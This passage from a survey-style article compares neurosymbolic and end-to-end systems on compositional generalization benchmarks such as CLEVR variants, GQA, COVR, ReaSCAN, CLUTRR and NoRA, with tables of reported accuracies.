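Correct programs would bring NS-VQA to 100%, but only because the same programs generated the answers. Supplying correct programs to the module networks is a more informative test because their modules have to learn what each instruction does. With correct programs, the older design scored only 44.8% on the simpler "or" test. Its modules pass whole grids of image features to one another. Bahdanau and colleagues built modules that pass on a single short vector instead, and the average score rose from 73.8% to 94.4%. Further experiments suggested that compressing the output was a key reason. The older modules had generalized almost perfectly on SQOOP when given the right tree, and the researchers do not explain why the two results differ.

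They also measured how much each system improved after training on 36 new questions per test. With the correct programs for these questions, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. With answers only, it scored above 99% on six but just 51.2% on the "and" test, because the translator had initially given the right program such a low probability that the search never tried it. MAC, which doesn't need to find a program, rose to 93.0% on the "and" test but stayed at 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison tests. A system that uses explicit programs can therefore learn almost perfectly from a few examples if it finds the right program, but gains little if it doesn't.

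Questions that people write are harder still. On CLEVR-Humans, a set of such questions about the same images, NS-VQA scored about 67% after further training. When both systems had 500 programs to learn from, NS-VQA scored 67.8% and a module network with a learned executor scored 49.2%, but with 18,000 programs they were almost level. Bahdanau and colleagues note that some of these questions, such as "Are all the balls small?", need reasoning that CLEVR doesn't cover.

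### A language model as the translator: NeSyCoCo

A language model trained on a lot of English might avoid the translator's mistakes. LEFT, by Hsu and colleagues, already used one to write programs, and *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025) builds on it, using Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Given "Point to the blue square", the model writes a program that finds the object x for which blue(x) and square(x) both hold. It also chooses the names of the concepts, so nobody has to list them in advance. A conventional grammar parser supplies the sentence's structure as extra context.

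NeSyCoCo uses soft logic. A single network takes an object's visual features and a word vector for a concept, and returns a score between 0 and 1. "And" multiplies two scores, "not" subtracts a score from 1, "exists" takes the highest score, and counting adds the scores. An object that scores 0.9 for "blue" and 0.1 for "square" therefore scores 0.09 for "blue square". This allows training the whole system from answers, but the executor is no longer exact. For example, ten objects that each score 0.05 for "red" count as half a red object. In LEFT, scores have no fixed range and "and" takes the lower of the two, so a concept that tends to get low scores has too much influence.

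On CoGenT's condition B, NeSyCoCo scored 78.8%, and LEFT and MDETR both scored 76.2%. Kamali and colleagues call this state of the art, but FiLM had reached the same 78.8% in 2018 without programs. A better translator can't help much here because the question forms haven't changed and the vision network still learns from condition A's images.

ReaSCAN is a better example. It gives a system commands about objects on a grid, and seven test sets contain new combinations of properties, relations or clauses. Kamali and colleagues scored only whether the system found the right object.

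| System | Average of seven tests | Test with "that is" instead of "and" | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo | 97.5 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| LEFT | 92.3 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| Syntax-guided transformer | 85.2 | 21.7 | 95.8 |
| GroCoT, a transformer | 78.5 | 27.7 | 87.4 |

*Percent of objects found. The last column follows from the published scores.*

Nearly all of NeSyCoCo's 12-point lead over the best transformer comes from one test, which joins two relative clauses with "that is" instead of the "and" used in training. Llama can already treat the two wordings as equivalent, while the transformer had to learn this from ReaSCAN, whose training data never showed it. On the other six tests, the lead is 2 points. NeSyCoCo's gain over LEFT, another neurosymbolic model, comes mostly from its soft logic, which raised the average from 92.5% to 96.5%. The word vectors added 1 point and the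 grammar parser 0.2.

Kamali and colleagues also made CLEVR-SYN, which replaces concept names in CLEVR's programs with similar words, such as "large" with "huge" or "cube" with "box". NeSyCoCo scored 92.1% with one replacement, 81.2% with up to three and 73.4% with all names replaced. LEFT scored 81.9%, 64.8% and 49.5%. LEFT was bound to do badly because it has a separate network for each concept name and none trained for "huge". NeSyCoCo's success depends on the word. Its scores for "huge" and "large" have a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation is 0.06 for "box" and "cube" and −0.02 for "ball" and "sphere". Since the test changes the programs directly, it doesn't show whether the language model would have translated "box" as "cube".

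Language models still make errors when translating questions into programs. On three harder CLEVR variants, LEFT scored 100%, 92% and 100% with correct programs, but 94%, 75% and 87% with programs from a language model. NeSyCoCo scored 100%, 95% and 100% on these variants with correct programs, but Kamali and colleagues don't report its scores on them with programs from a language model.

### Vision-language models

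Most current systems that answer questions about images are vision-language models, single networks pretrained on large amounts of images and text. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two small ones in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, using questions that combine two CLEVR counts. A question might ask for the difference between the number of things in the scene and the number of other things made of the same material as the tiny cube. In one condition, they gave the model the correct counts and no image, which is an oracle test of everything after the counting.

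| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Molmo2-O-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Report the two counts from the image | 56.3 | 20.9 |
| Answer from the correct counts | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| Answer from the image | 37.5 | 32.4 |
| Answer from the image, after fine-tuning on answers | 93.7 | 87.7 |
| Same, but trained to write the counts first | 95.4 | 92.0 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Wang and colleagues.*

The models could do the arithmetic, but their main weakness was counting, which takes both perception and several steps of reasoning. Even on questions where Qwen could report both counts and could answer correctly when given them, it got the direct question wrong 54.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 158,000 questions removed most of the errors, and training the model to write the counts before the answer gained another 2 to 4 points. Those written counts resemble NS-VQA's intermediate results, although the network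 still does the final arithmetic itself.

The test scenes were of the same kind as the fine-tuning scenes, so these results don't measure OOD generalization. The models also have only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems of late 2026. CoGenT would be hard to apply to any such model, because it works only if a system has never seen a red cube, and nobody can keep red cubes out of pretraining data on that scale.

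## Questions about photographs: four tests side by side

CLEVR has only three kinds of objects, but photographs contain thousands, often with several names each. *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) adapts NS-VQA's design to photographs and compares it with end-to-end networks on four kinds of unfamiliar input.

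### The datasets and the systems

The four tests used three datasets. GQA and COVR have questions generated from templates, with a program for every question and a correct scene graph for every photograph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each COVR question is about one to five photographs, as in "How many images have 2 bottles?" People wrote the questions in VQA, which has no scene graphs or programs.

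In Zhu and colleagues' neurosymbolic system, a pretrained network generates a scene graph for each photograph, and a fine-tuned language model replaces NS-VQA's translator. The researchers tried three language models, and the scores below are for T5 unless otherwise noted. A program may search for a "bird" where the scene graph has a "parrot", so they also built a dictionary of such matches from the training data. These mismatches affected 9.5% of GQA's validation questions, and the dictionary resolved almost all of them.

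The end-to-end systems were VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VinVL, transformers from 2019 to 2021 pretrained on images and text. Their fine-tuning used only images, questions and answers, so the neurosymbolic system learned from more information. The researchers also ran an oracle test with the correct scene graphs.

### Small drops and high scores

One test swaps one object for another in GQA questions, so a question about a dog might become one about a bench. A set of slightly altered questions like this is called a contrast set.

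Another test, segment-combine, splits up the photographs in a COVR question. Suppose the question is how many of three photographs have two bottles, and the answer is 2. The model answers the question three times, each time with one of the original photographs and unrelated replacements for the other two. The three answers should be 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. For yes-or-no questions, the combined answer is yes if any of the separate answers is yes.

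| Test | Network, original | Network, changed | Neurosymbolic, original | Neurosymbolic, changed | Neurosymbolic, changed, correct scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, objects swapped (VinVL) | 89.1 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 85.0 |
| COVR, yes or no, photographs split up (VisualBERT) | 72.1 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 99.7 |
| COVR, counting, photographs split up (VisualBERT) | 55.8 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 99.7 |

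*Accuracy in percent, from Zhu and colleagues. The network in each row is in parentheses.*

On GQA, VinVL lost almost 16 points and the neurosymbolic system lost 0.2, but they ended less than a point apart because VinVL had been nearly 15 points ahead on the original questions. VinVL is therefore the better choice if one system has to handle both sets. The neurosymbolic system barely dropped partly because it was already making many mistakes, and the photographs it misread were the same in both sets.

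The neurosymbolic system had a real lead on the segment-combine test. VisualBERT answered "no" to 93% of the split-up yes-or-no questions and scored about as well as guessing. COVR's training questions come with distracting photographs, and Zhu and colleagues think the networks learned to associate many irrelevant photographs with "no" or 0. The neurosymbolic program checks each photograph separately and then counts, so splitting the question up can hardly change the total. People built that consistency into the program language, so the system did not have to learn it.

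With correct scene graphs, the neurosymbolic system gets almost every COVR question in the table right. Without them, it gets about half of the counting questions wrong, and nearly all of these errors come from perception. On GQA, correct scene graphs would add 11 points, but another 15 points of error would remain, so some errors must also come from the programs or the matching of names.

Zhu and colleagues made their own contrast sets for COVR by changing words like "at least" and "all". When they replaced "at least" with "less than", which reverses the right answer, VisualBERT fell from 87.6% to 21.1% on one type of yes-or-no question. The end-to-end networks had mostly repeated their old answers. The neurosymbolic system with BART as its translator fell from 75.1% to 52.3%, much better than VisualBERT but about what random guessing would score. Correct scene graphs raised its score only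 to 64.0%, so the problem here was the translator. The system did no better when "no less than" replaced "at least", which leaves the right answer unchanged. It scored 49.9%, and VisualBERT scored 68.3%.

The translator learned quickly, though. After the researchers added five "less than" examples to the training set, the T5 version rose from 52.9% to 70.7%, and VisualBERT rose from 21.1% to 45.5%. NS-VQA also recovered on CLOSURE when given a few correct programs.

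### Who does the generalizing?

The third test uses COVR's compositional splits. Some hold out a combination of familiar properties, such as counting together with an attribute. Others hold out a whole question template. For example, training might include "What is the child sitting on?" and "Is the child sitting on a swing?", but no question of the form "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?"

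COVR's own program language made this last question hopeless. The question's program needs an operation called *choose_name*, which picks one of two object names and appears only in programs for the held-out template. The translator would have had to produce an instruction it had never seen.

Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote the language, so that *choose_name(branch, swing)* became *choose(name, branch, swing)*. The translator had seen *choose* in questions about attributes and *name* in questions like "What is the child sitting on?", so it only had to combine them. Similar changes cut the language from 33 operations to 17 (the paper's appendix lists 18). The researchers also replaced a check that stopped the program when, say, "the boy" matched several boys, and the program now continues with the first boy.

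| Held out of training | Text-only network | VisualBERT | Neurosymbolic, original language | Neurosymbolic, new language | New language, correct scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two objects | 52.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| Whether all of a group share an attribute | 50.4 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Checking an attribute | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 34.4 |
| Combinations of familiar properties (average of three splits) | 43.8 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 71.6 | 99.7 |

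*Accuracy in percent, from Zhu and colleagues. The text-only network never saw the photographs but had trained on the held-out questions.*

On the held-out templates, the new language raised the system's score from zero to between 25% and 46%. Some of the gain came from T5, which did combine *choose* with *name*. But the language's designers knew which question types the test would withhold when they made choosing one operation with different arguments. This turned an unseen symbol into a new combination of seen symbols, and VisualBERT got no comparable help. A stricter test would fix the language first and then hold out a question type that its designers hadn't planned for.

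Even with this help, the system scored below the text-only network on all three templates. Giving it correct scene graphs hardly changed that, so the translator was again the weak part. VisualBERT scored zero on questions where guessing would get about half right, which suggests that it was giving the wrong kind of answer. It did well on the second template because training included questions with similar wording, such as whether a dog in grass and a dog in water have the same color. The programs for those training questions look quite different from the template's, and Zhu and colleagues think this combination made the template easier for the network and harder for the translator.

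The last row is the best evidence for the neurosymbolic system. When nothing was held out, both systems averaged 72% on these questions. With the combinations held out, the neurosymbolic system kept almost all of its accuracy, while VisualBERT lost about 6 points. The rewriting mattered little here, since accuracy with the original language was 70.3%.

### From GQA to VQA

In the fourth test, the systems train on one dataset and answer questions from another. LXMERT trained on GQA got 86.4% of VQA's yes-or-no questions and 78.7% of its open questions right, about 11 points less on each than when it trained on VQA. The neurosymbolic system, also trained on GQA, got 52.0% and 8.3% on VQA, compared with 78.6% and 60.1% on GQA's own questions.

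About 80% of its programs on VQA stopped with an error because the scene graph lacked an object that the program searched for, compared with about 5% on GQA. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 questions by hand and found that more than three quarters of the programs were correct. Typically, a program searched for a "mattress" that the scene graph may have listed as a "bed". Fewer than 10% of the questions needed an operation that the language lacked. The researchers had left out counting questions, which make up about 13% of VQA and which a translator trained on GQA can't express, so results on all of VQA would probably have been even worse.

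They could not train the neurosymbolic system on VQA because it needs programs and scene graphs, while LXMERT needs only answers. They think better name matching and a stronger scene graph generator might fix the transfer, and the hand check supports this.

### Language models that write the program

Newer systems avoid the fixed list of objects. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write Python code that calls pretrained vision models, with no further training. To count the black cats in a photograph, the program uses a detector to find the cats and another model to pick out the black ones, then counts those. The detector takes an object's name as input, so a program that looks for a mattress doesn't depend on what somebody else called it. VisProg (2023) works similarly but uses its own small programming language.

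Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, found that much of ViperGPT's advantage came from its designers choosing a different set of tools for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the same full set every time, ViperGPT's average gain over BLIP-2, an end-to-end network it uses as a tool, fell from 8.7% to −0.8%. With BLIP-2 as its only tool, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on questions without multiple-choice options. Its programs also crashed more often on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark, at 12–18% on multiple-choice questions compared with 1–2% on the kinds it was designed for.

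Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* that the vision models cause most of VisProg's errors, as with Zhu and colleagues' system. VisProg scored 48.6% on GQA with one question-answering network and 56.3% with a newer one.

Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, trained both halves of such a system, called VALOR, using other models to judge its programs and detections. On a sample of GQA, VALOR scored 63.0%, compared with 46.9% for VisProg and 42.0% for ViperGPT. Eight of VALOR's points came from using a better detector with the same programs. GRIT, an end-to-end model with a small base network, beat VALOR on GQA, 75.0% to 64.4%, although Marsili and Gkioxari warn that GRIT's base model may have seen test data.

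Programs help more when a question requires measurement. The questions in Omni3D-Bench are about real sizes and distances in photographs, and a program can combine an object's size in the image with its estimated depth. VALOR scored 44.0% on this benchmark, and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 35.0%. But one of VALOR's tools is GPT-5-mini, which is newer than GPT-4o, so the programs may not account for the whole difference. On a counting benchmark, VALOR scored 75.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.6%.

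Some systems now write part of their own program language, which Zhu and colleagues did by hand. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025) introduces VADAR, in which language models add functions as the questions require them. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) describes a system that first solves some problems and then turns the recurring steps into functions. Marsili and Gkioxari compared VADAR with VisProg, using GPT-4o to write the programs in both. VADAR scored about the same as VisProg on GQA (46.1% and 46.9%) but much higher on Omni3D-Bench (38.9% and 17.8%). According to VADAR's project page, errors by the vision models are the most common failure, and the system has trouble with questions of five or more steps.

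### What the tools add in 2026

Current vision-language models can call tools themselves, for example to crop or enlarge part of a photograph, but these tools don't always help. *AdaReasoner* (2026) reports that tools raised GPT-5's score on a planning puzzle from 55.6% to 71.4%, but lowered its scores on V*, a test of finding details in images, from 72.2% to 67.0% on objects' attributes and from 78.9% to 75.0% on spatial relationships.

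Training a model to use tools may mostly improve its own abilities rather than its use of the tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) followed two models through such training on six benchmarks and found that most of the gain came from the models' own abilities. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that a tool's output often has no causal effect on the answer. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model with tools and then gradually took them away. Without any tools, the model beat most tool-using methods across 13 benchmarks and needed much less computation to run.

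Turning a photograph into symbols probably loses less now than it did in 2022. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), agents rewrote the images from 200 visual questions as drawing code. Accuracy was 69.0% when answering from the code and 74.0% when answering from the original images. That gap is 5 points, whereas perfect scene graphs would have added 50 points to Zhu and colleagues' counting score, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison.

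Writing a program also doesn't guarantee a general rule. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solve Vision with Code*, gave coding agents 500 generated visual puzzles that had to be answered with a video. The agents wrote programs to draw the videos, and the best, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.923, compared with 0.670 for the best video-generating network. Some of the programs worked out the answer from the image and could solve another puzzle of the same kind. In others, the agent had found the answer itself and typed it into the code, so the program would not carry over to a new puzzle.

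None of these comparisons controls how the test images differ from the training images. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) controlled this difference in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, using handwritten digits instead of photographs. They trained models to tell whether the number of ones in an image of three binary digits is odd, then tested them on images of seven digits.

| System | Three digits | Seven digits |
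|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, fine-tuned on answers | 99.8 | 52.0 |
| ViperGPT | 85.7 | 42.7 |
| Vision-language model reads digits, fixed rule gives answer | 97.4 | 60.3 |
| Same, fine-tuned to read digits | 99.8 | 83.8 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Chen, Vergari and Zhao.*

The researchers gave the last two systems the correct rule and also trained the last one on labels for each digit, so their lead on seven digits is expected. The more useful result is that learning to read three digits carried over to seven much better than learning to answer questions about three digits did. The network's reading ability still limited the result. ViperGPT was limited in the same way. On a related task of adding two numbers, its detector could not separate the digits, and its score fell to almost zero.

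### Would more data be enough?

If networks only need better training, the kind of data matters. Even LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple". *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tested whether more images of familiar pairings make up for missing ones. It trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as color and shape, mostly on synthetic images.

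With three values for each property and one pairing for each value, the researchers raised the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000, but accuracy on unseen pairings remained 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones. Adding more pairings did help. Once training covered at least three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets. That coverage would be hard to reach with photographs, where the number of possible pairings is enormous.

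The networks that generalized well had learned a particular internal structure. Their vector for a red square was close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". With that structure, a network can work out a blue square it has never seen:

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square

The researchers proved that if the vectors add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, two pairings for each value are enough to get every other pairing right. Large pretrained networks have some of this structure. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, each identified certain properties in new pairings with over 90% accuracy, but did much worse on other properties.

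The same researchers later proved that a network needs this structure to generalize to unseen combinations, at least in an idealized case where a simple linear classifier reads off each property and must give the same answers whichever valid set of pairings it trained on (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*). In that case, the directions for different properties must also be at right angles to one another. In CLIP, DINO and a similar network called SigLIP, the structure was only partly present, and the models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations. The structure isn't symbolic in the sense used here, because no person writes the vectors and no executor applies rules to them, but it represents each property separately, as symbols for "blue" and "square" would.

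## Family relations from a given graph: CLUTRR and rule learners

On photographs, neurosymbolic systems made many of their errors while turning the picture into symbols. Giving a system the correct symbols from the start is one way to test its reasoning alone, and the benchmark *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) allows this. Each item is a short story about an invented family and a question about how two of its members are related, which the story doesn't state. Each story has a corresponding graph in which the people are points and each stated relation is a labeled link. A system can receive either the story or the graph, and the results here are for the graph. Scores are much lower when a system has to extract the relations from the story.

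### Rules and chains

The software behind CLUTRR generates a random family, then picks the relation that will be the answer, such as "granddaughter". It replaces that relation with two others that together imply it, replaces one of those in the same way, and continues until it has enough facts for the story.

The replacements come from a table of 16 rules, each of which combines two relations that share a person into a third. For example, a child's child is a grandchild, and a spouse's parent is a parent-in-law.

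Suppose a graph has four facts: Mia's husband is Leo, Leo's son is Sam, Sam's sister is Ivy, and Ivy's daughter is Zoe. To find out what Zoe is to Mia, one merges neighboring relations until only one is left:

1. The chain starts as husband, son, sister, daughter.
2. A spouse's child is one's own child, so Sam is Mia's son. The chain is now son, sister, daughter.
3. A child's sibling is also one's child, so Ivy is Mia's daughter. The chain is now daughter, daughter.
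4. A child's child is a grandchild, so Zoe is Mia's granddaughter.

The order of the merges matters. If we start at the other end, Sam's sister's daughter is his niece, which leaves husband, son, niece. The first two merge into "son", but the table has no rule for a son's niece, so no further merge is possible. A system therefore needs both the rules and a way to choose the order, or it has to try every order.

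Systems train on chains of two and three relations, or two to four, and are tested on chains of up to ten. Sinha and colleagues kept some of the longer combinations out of training, but they advise against holding out any two-relation chains, because a system needs those to learn how each pair combines. A two-relation example is practically a rule, such as "if B is A's son and C is B's daughter, then C is A's granddaughter." The training data therefore contain the rule table in plain form, and CLUTRR with the graph given mostly tests length generalization.

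### What graph networks do

The natural neural baseline is a graph neural network, which gives each person a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of linked people. Sinha and colleagues used a graph attention network, which also learns how much weight to give each neighbor. It was almost perfect on new chains of three relations, but its accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew. Adding four-relation chains to the training set improved its accuracy more than that of any text-based network.

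Part of the fall probably comes from the network running only three rounds of updates, which means a person's vector can't reflect anything more than three relations away. On a ten-relation chain, the vectors for the two people in the question contain nothing about the four middle relations, which can affect the answer only through a summary of the whole graph.

The network was also sensitive to extra facts. After training on graphs with a single chain, it scored 100% on similar graphs but only 24% on graphs where added facts made a second route between people on the chain. When trained on graphs with such extra routes, it scored 98% on them.

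### Proving the answer backward

Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) introduced a neurosymbolic alternative, Conditional Theorem Provers (CTPs), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. A CTP starts from a possible answer, called the goal, and looks for facts that would prove it. If no fact matches the goal, the CTP replaces it with two smaller goals.

In the example, the goal might be to prove that Zoe is Mia's grandchild. The rule "a child's child is a grandchild" turns this into two goals: some person must be Mia's child, and Zoe must be that person's child. Ivy fits the second, because Zoe is her daughter in the graph. The system then has to prove that Ivy is Mia's child, which leads to Sam and then to Leo. It stops when every remaining goal is a fact in the graph.

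Matching is approximate, so the system can learn by ordinary training. Each relation is a vector, and the similarity of two vectors is a number between 0 and 1. A proof's score is the lowest similarity among its matches, and a goal's score is that of its best proof. If "grandpa" and "grandfather" have a similarity of 0.9 and everything else in a proof matches exactly, the proof scores 0.9.

Earlier systems of this kind tried every rule on every goal, which became far too slow. A CTP instead generates a few rules to suit the goal. In the simplest version, three learned functions turn the goal's relation vector g into the three relations of a rule:

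f₀(g)(X, Y) ← f₁(g)(X, Z) and f₂(g)(Z, Y)

X and Y are the people in the goal, and Z is anyone who links them. In the first version, each function multiplies g by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. In the second, f₁ and f₂ can only produce mixtures of known relations. The third picks rules from a memory. On a dataset about relations between countries, a CTP generated two rules per goal, while its predecessor had to go through sixty.

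The learned rules are readable because one can look up the known relation nearest to each vector. On CLUTRR, the CTPs found rules such as "a child of one's spouse is one's child". The designers specified that the rule combines two relations that share a person, and the system learned which relations to use.

Minervini and colleagues compared CTPs with graph attention networks, graph convolutional networks (a simpler type without learned weights for each neighbor) and several networks that read the facts as a list. The baselines mostly handled four and five relations, but their accuracy dropped quickly beyond that, even when the researchers chose the baselines' settings on graphs with nine relations, a length also used in the test. The LSTM, the type of recurrent network that failed on SCAN, was an exception and did surprisingly well in every experiment. CTPs still beat it at nine relations,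 but with weaker statistical significance than against the other baselines.

### Merging relations along a path

R5 (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) loses almost no accuracy on the longest chains, where CTPs lose some. It lists the paths between the two people and merges neighboring relations, as in the example with Mia and Zoe. A neural network chooses which pair to merge next, helped by a tree search over sequences of merges. R5 then looks up the result of each merge in an explicit rule memory.

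If the memory has no rule for a pair of relations, R5 creates a placeholder relation. For example, it might merge "husband" and "son" into "relation 1". If a later training answer shows that relation 1 is the same as "son", R5 replaces the placeholder in every rule that uses it. Each rule has a score that rises when the rule contributes to correct answers, and R5 keeps only the rules with high scores.

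| System | Training chains | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, simplest version | 2–3 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 89 | 89 |
| CTP, mixtures of known relations | 2–3 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 94 | 89 | 90 |
| R5 | 2–3 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| CTP, simplest version | 2–4 | – | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| CTP, mixtures of known relations | 2–4 | – | 99 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
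| R5 | 2–4 | – | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

*Accuracy in percent by the number of relations in the test chain, from Lu and colleagues.*

The gap between R5 and the CTPs at ten relations is about the size of the variation between runs, which was 7 points for CTPs trained on two and three relations. But R5's accuracy stays level from four relations to ten, as expected from a system that applies exact rules.

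NCRL, the system Cheng, Ahmed and Sun (2023) introduced in *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, keeps the merging but makes it softer. It slides a window of two or three relations along the path, scores how likely each group is to belong together, replaces the best group with a weighted blend of known relations, and repeats this until one is left. When the vocabulary has no name for a group, such as "brother's wife" in a vocabulary without sisters-in-law, NCRL can keep the group's own vector. Cheng and colleagues designed it to run on large databases, where they say CTPs and R5 are too slow.

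*Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) introduced a less specialized design. An Edge Transformer has a vector for every ordered pair of people, and updates the vector for (Mia, Zoe) using the vectors for (Mia, Ivy) and (Ivy, Zoe). It has no explicit rules, and the paper also applies it to CFQ and COGS, where the input isn't a graph. On CLUTRR it does well, though somewhat worse than CTPs, R5 and NCRL.

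EpiGNN, from *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024), is a graph neural network for problems in which no single path through the graph gives the answer. For example, one path may show that event A came before or during event B, and another that it came during or after, so A must have come during B. EpiGNN combines the values from different paths by taking their minimum or product, so a possibility survives only if every path allows it. It was trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones, using CLUTRR and problems about space and time, and the version that takes the minimum did best.

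### An attention layer that learns 62 rules

The best result came in November 2026 from *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which describes a new type of attention layer. Ordinary attention blends many candidates by score, and the blend gets blurrier as the number of candidates grows. Mohsenvand's layer keeps only the best candidate and the number of others that tie with it, and it passes on yes-or-no bits instead of a blend.

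For CLUTRR, the layer has one bit for each of twenty relations for every ordered pair of people. The bit for "Ivy is Mia's daughter" switches on if a rule derives it from Mia's relation to a third person, here Sam, and Sam's relation to Ivy. The layer does this for all pairs at once, so it doesn't have to choose the order in which to merge relations. In the example, the first loop finds that Sam is Mia's son, Ivy is Leo's daughter and Zoe is Sam's niece. The second finds that Ivy is Mia's daughter and Zoe is Leo's granddaughter, and the third finds that Zoe is Mia's granddaughter. The niece relation doesn't help derive this answer, but it does no harm because the layer can still use the other relations.

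Twenty relations allow 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible rules. The layer learns which ones to use from the answers to two-relation stories, after which the table stays fixed. In each of six runs, it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules, which are the 16 rules above with their gender versions counted separately. After training on chains of two to four relations, it correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten relations. Its only errors were on nine shorter stories, for which CLUTRR's own rules give two different answers.

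Such conflicts are easy to construct from the rule table. For example, the chain husband, daughter, grandfather gives two answers, depending on which relations are merged first. If the first two are merged, Mia's husband's daughter is Mia's daughter, and the girl's grandfather is Mia's father, because the table's rule is that a child's grandparent is one's parent. If the last two are merged first, the grandfather is the husband's father, and therefore Mia's father-in-law.

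The perfect score isn't a clean test of the training method, because Mohsenvand had scored four earlier builds on the test stories. On the split with training chains of two to four relations, the first build switched on all 8,000 rules and got 6.7% of the test right. The second learned the 62 true rules plus about 60 to 70 false ones and scored at least 97.5%. The third had around 100 false rules and scored between 46.6% and 62.9%. The fourth learned exactly the right table, and its results differ from the final build's by two stories in one run. The validation stories could not have guided these changes, because they are as short as the training stories and false rules cause most of their errors on long chains.

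Still, the learned table is good evidence, because anyone can check it against the benchmark's rules, and a correct table works for chains of any length. The test scores don't show whether someone who had never seen long chains would have chosen this training method.

The layer learns from answers by gradient descent, as neural networks do, but it answers questions by applying discrete rules to discrete symbols, which makes it symbolic in the sense used here. Differentiable inductive logic programming similarly combines neural learning with symbolic computation. An Edge Transformer also updates each pair through a third person, but it passes along continuous vectors, so it remains a neural network. Mohsenvand's version of this design became symbolic once its state consisted of one bit per named relation.

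### When one path is not enough

CLUTRR is now solved when the graph is given, but this may be partly because the systems were built to fit it. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues make this objection in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (October 2025). In CLUTRR, the answer can always be found by combining the relations along a single path between the two people, because the software builds each question from such a path. R5 and NCRL assume that every answer can be found this way.

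In their counterexample, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, but one can work this out only with the help of Wes, who isn't on any path between them. A simple family with this property has three facts: Ann is Pat's sister, Pat is Todd's parent, and Pat is Wes's wife. The path from Ann to Todd runs through Pat and shows that Ann is an aunt, but not whether she is a maternal or a paternal aunt, because the path doesn't include Pat's sex. The link to Wes shows that Pat is a woman, but R5 and NCRL discard it before they start merging.

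An Edge Transformer could in principle use the facts about Wes, because it updates its representation of each pair of people using every third person. Wes is Ann's sister's husband, and Todd is Wes's wife's child, so Todd's mother must be Ann's sister. This route passes through Pat twice (Ann, Pat, Wes, Pat, Todd), so it isn't a path in the usual sense.

Das and colleagues built a benchmark called NoRA around such cases. Besides family relations, it has facts about schoolmates, colleagues and where people live, and some facts are ambiguous. For example, a story might include the facts that Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, that Mary is his colleague, and that her son John goes to school and lives in Rome. Under NoRA's rules, schoolchildren live with their parents and colleagues live in the same place, so Bob must live in Rome.

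The training problems need at most six steps of inference and at most two links off the path. Four test sets each go beyond training in one respect: the number of steps, the amount of ambiguity, the amount of going back and forth (measured as inference steps per person or place involved), or the number of off-path links. The researchers also trained and tested the systems on stories without ambiguity. An answer is correct only if it includes exactly the relations that hold between the two people.

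| Test set | Edge Transformer, one relation per pair | Edge Transformer, relations averaged | EpiGNN, product version | R-GCN, a standard graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training problems | 88.5 | 90.0 | 52.0 | 34.7 |
| More steps | 74.1 | 49.3 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| More ambiguity | 70.3 | 79.0 | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| More back and forth | 24.5 | 78.5 | 15.6 | 5.1 |
| Three or more off-path links | 6.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
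| No ambiguity, like the training problems | 80.0 | 80.0 | 53.9 | 57.9 |
| No ambiguity, more steps | 82.2 | 49.4 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| No ambiguity, more back and forth | 10.4 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No ambiguity, three or more off-path links | 11.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

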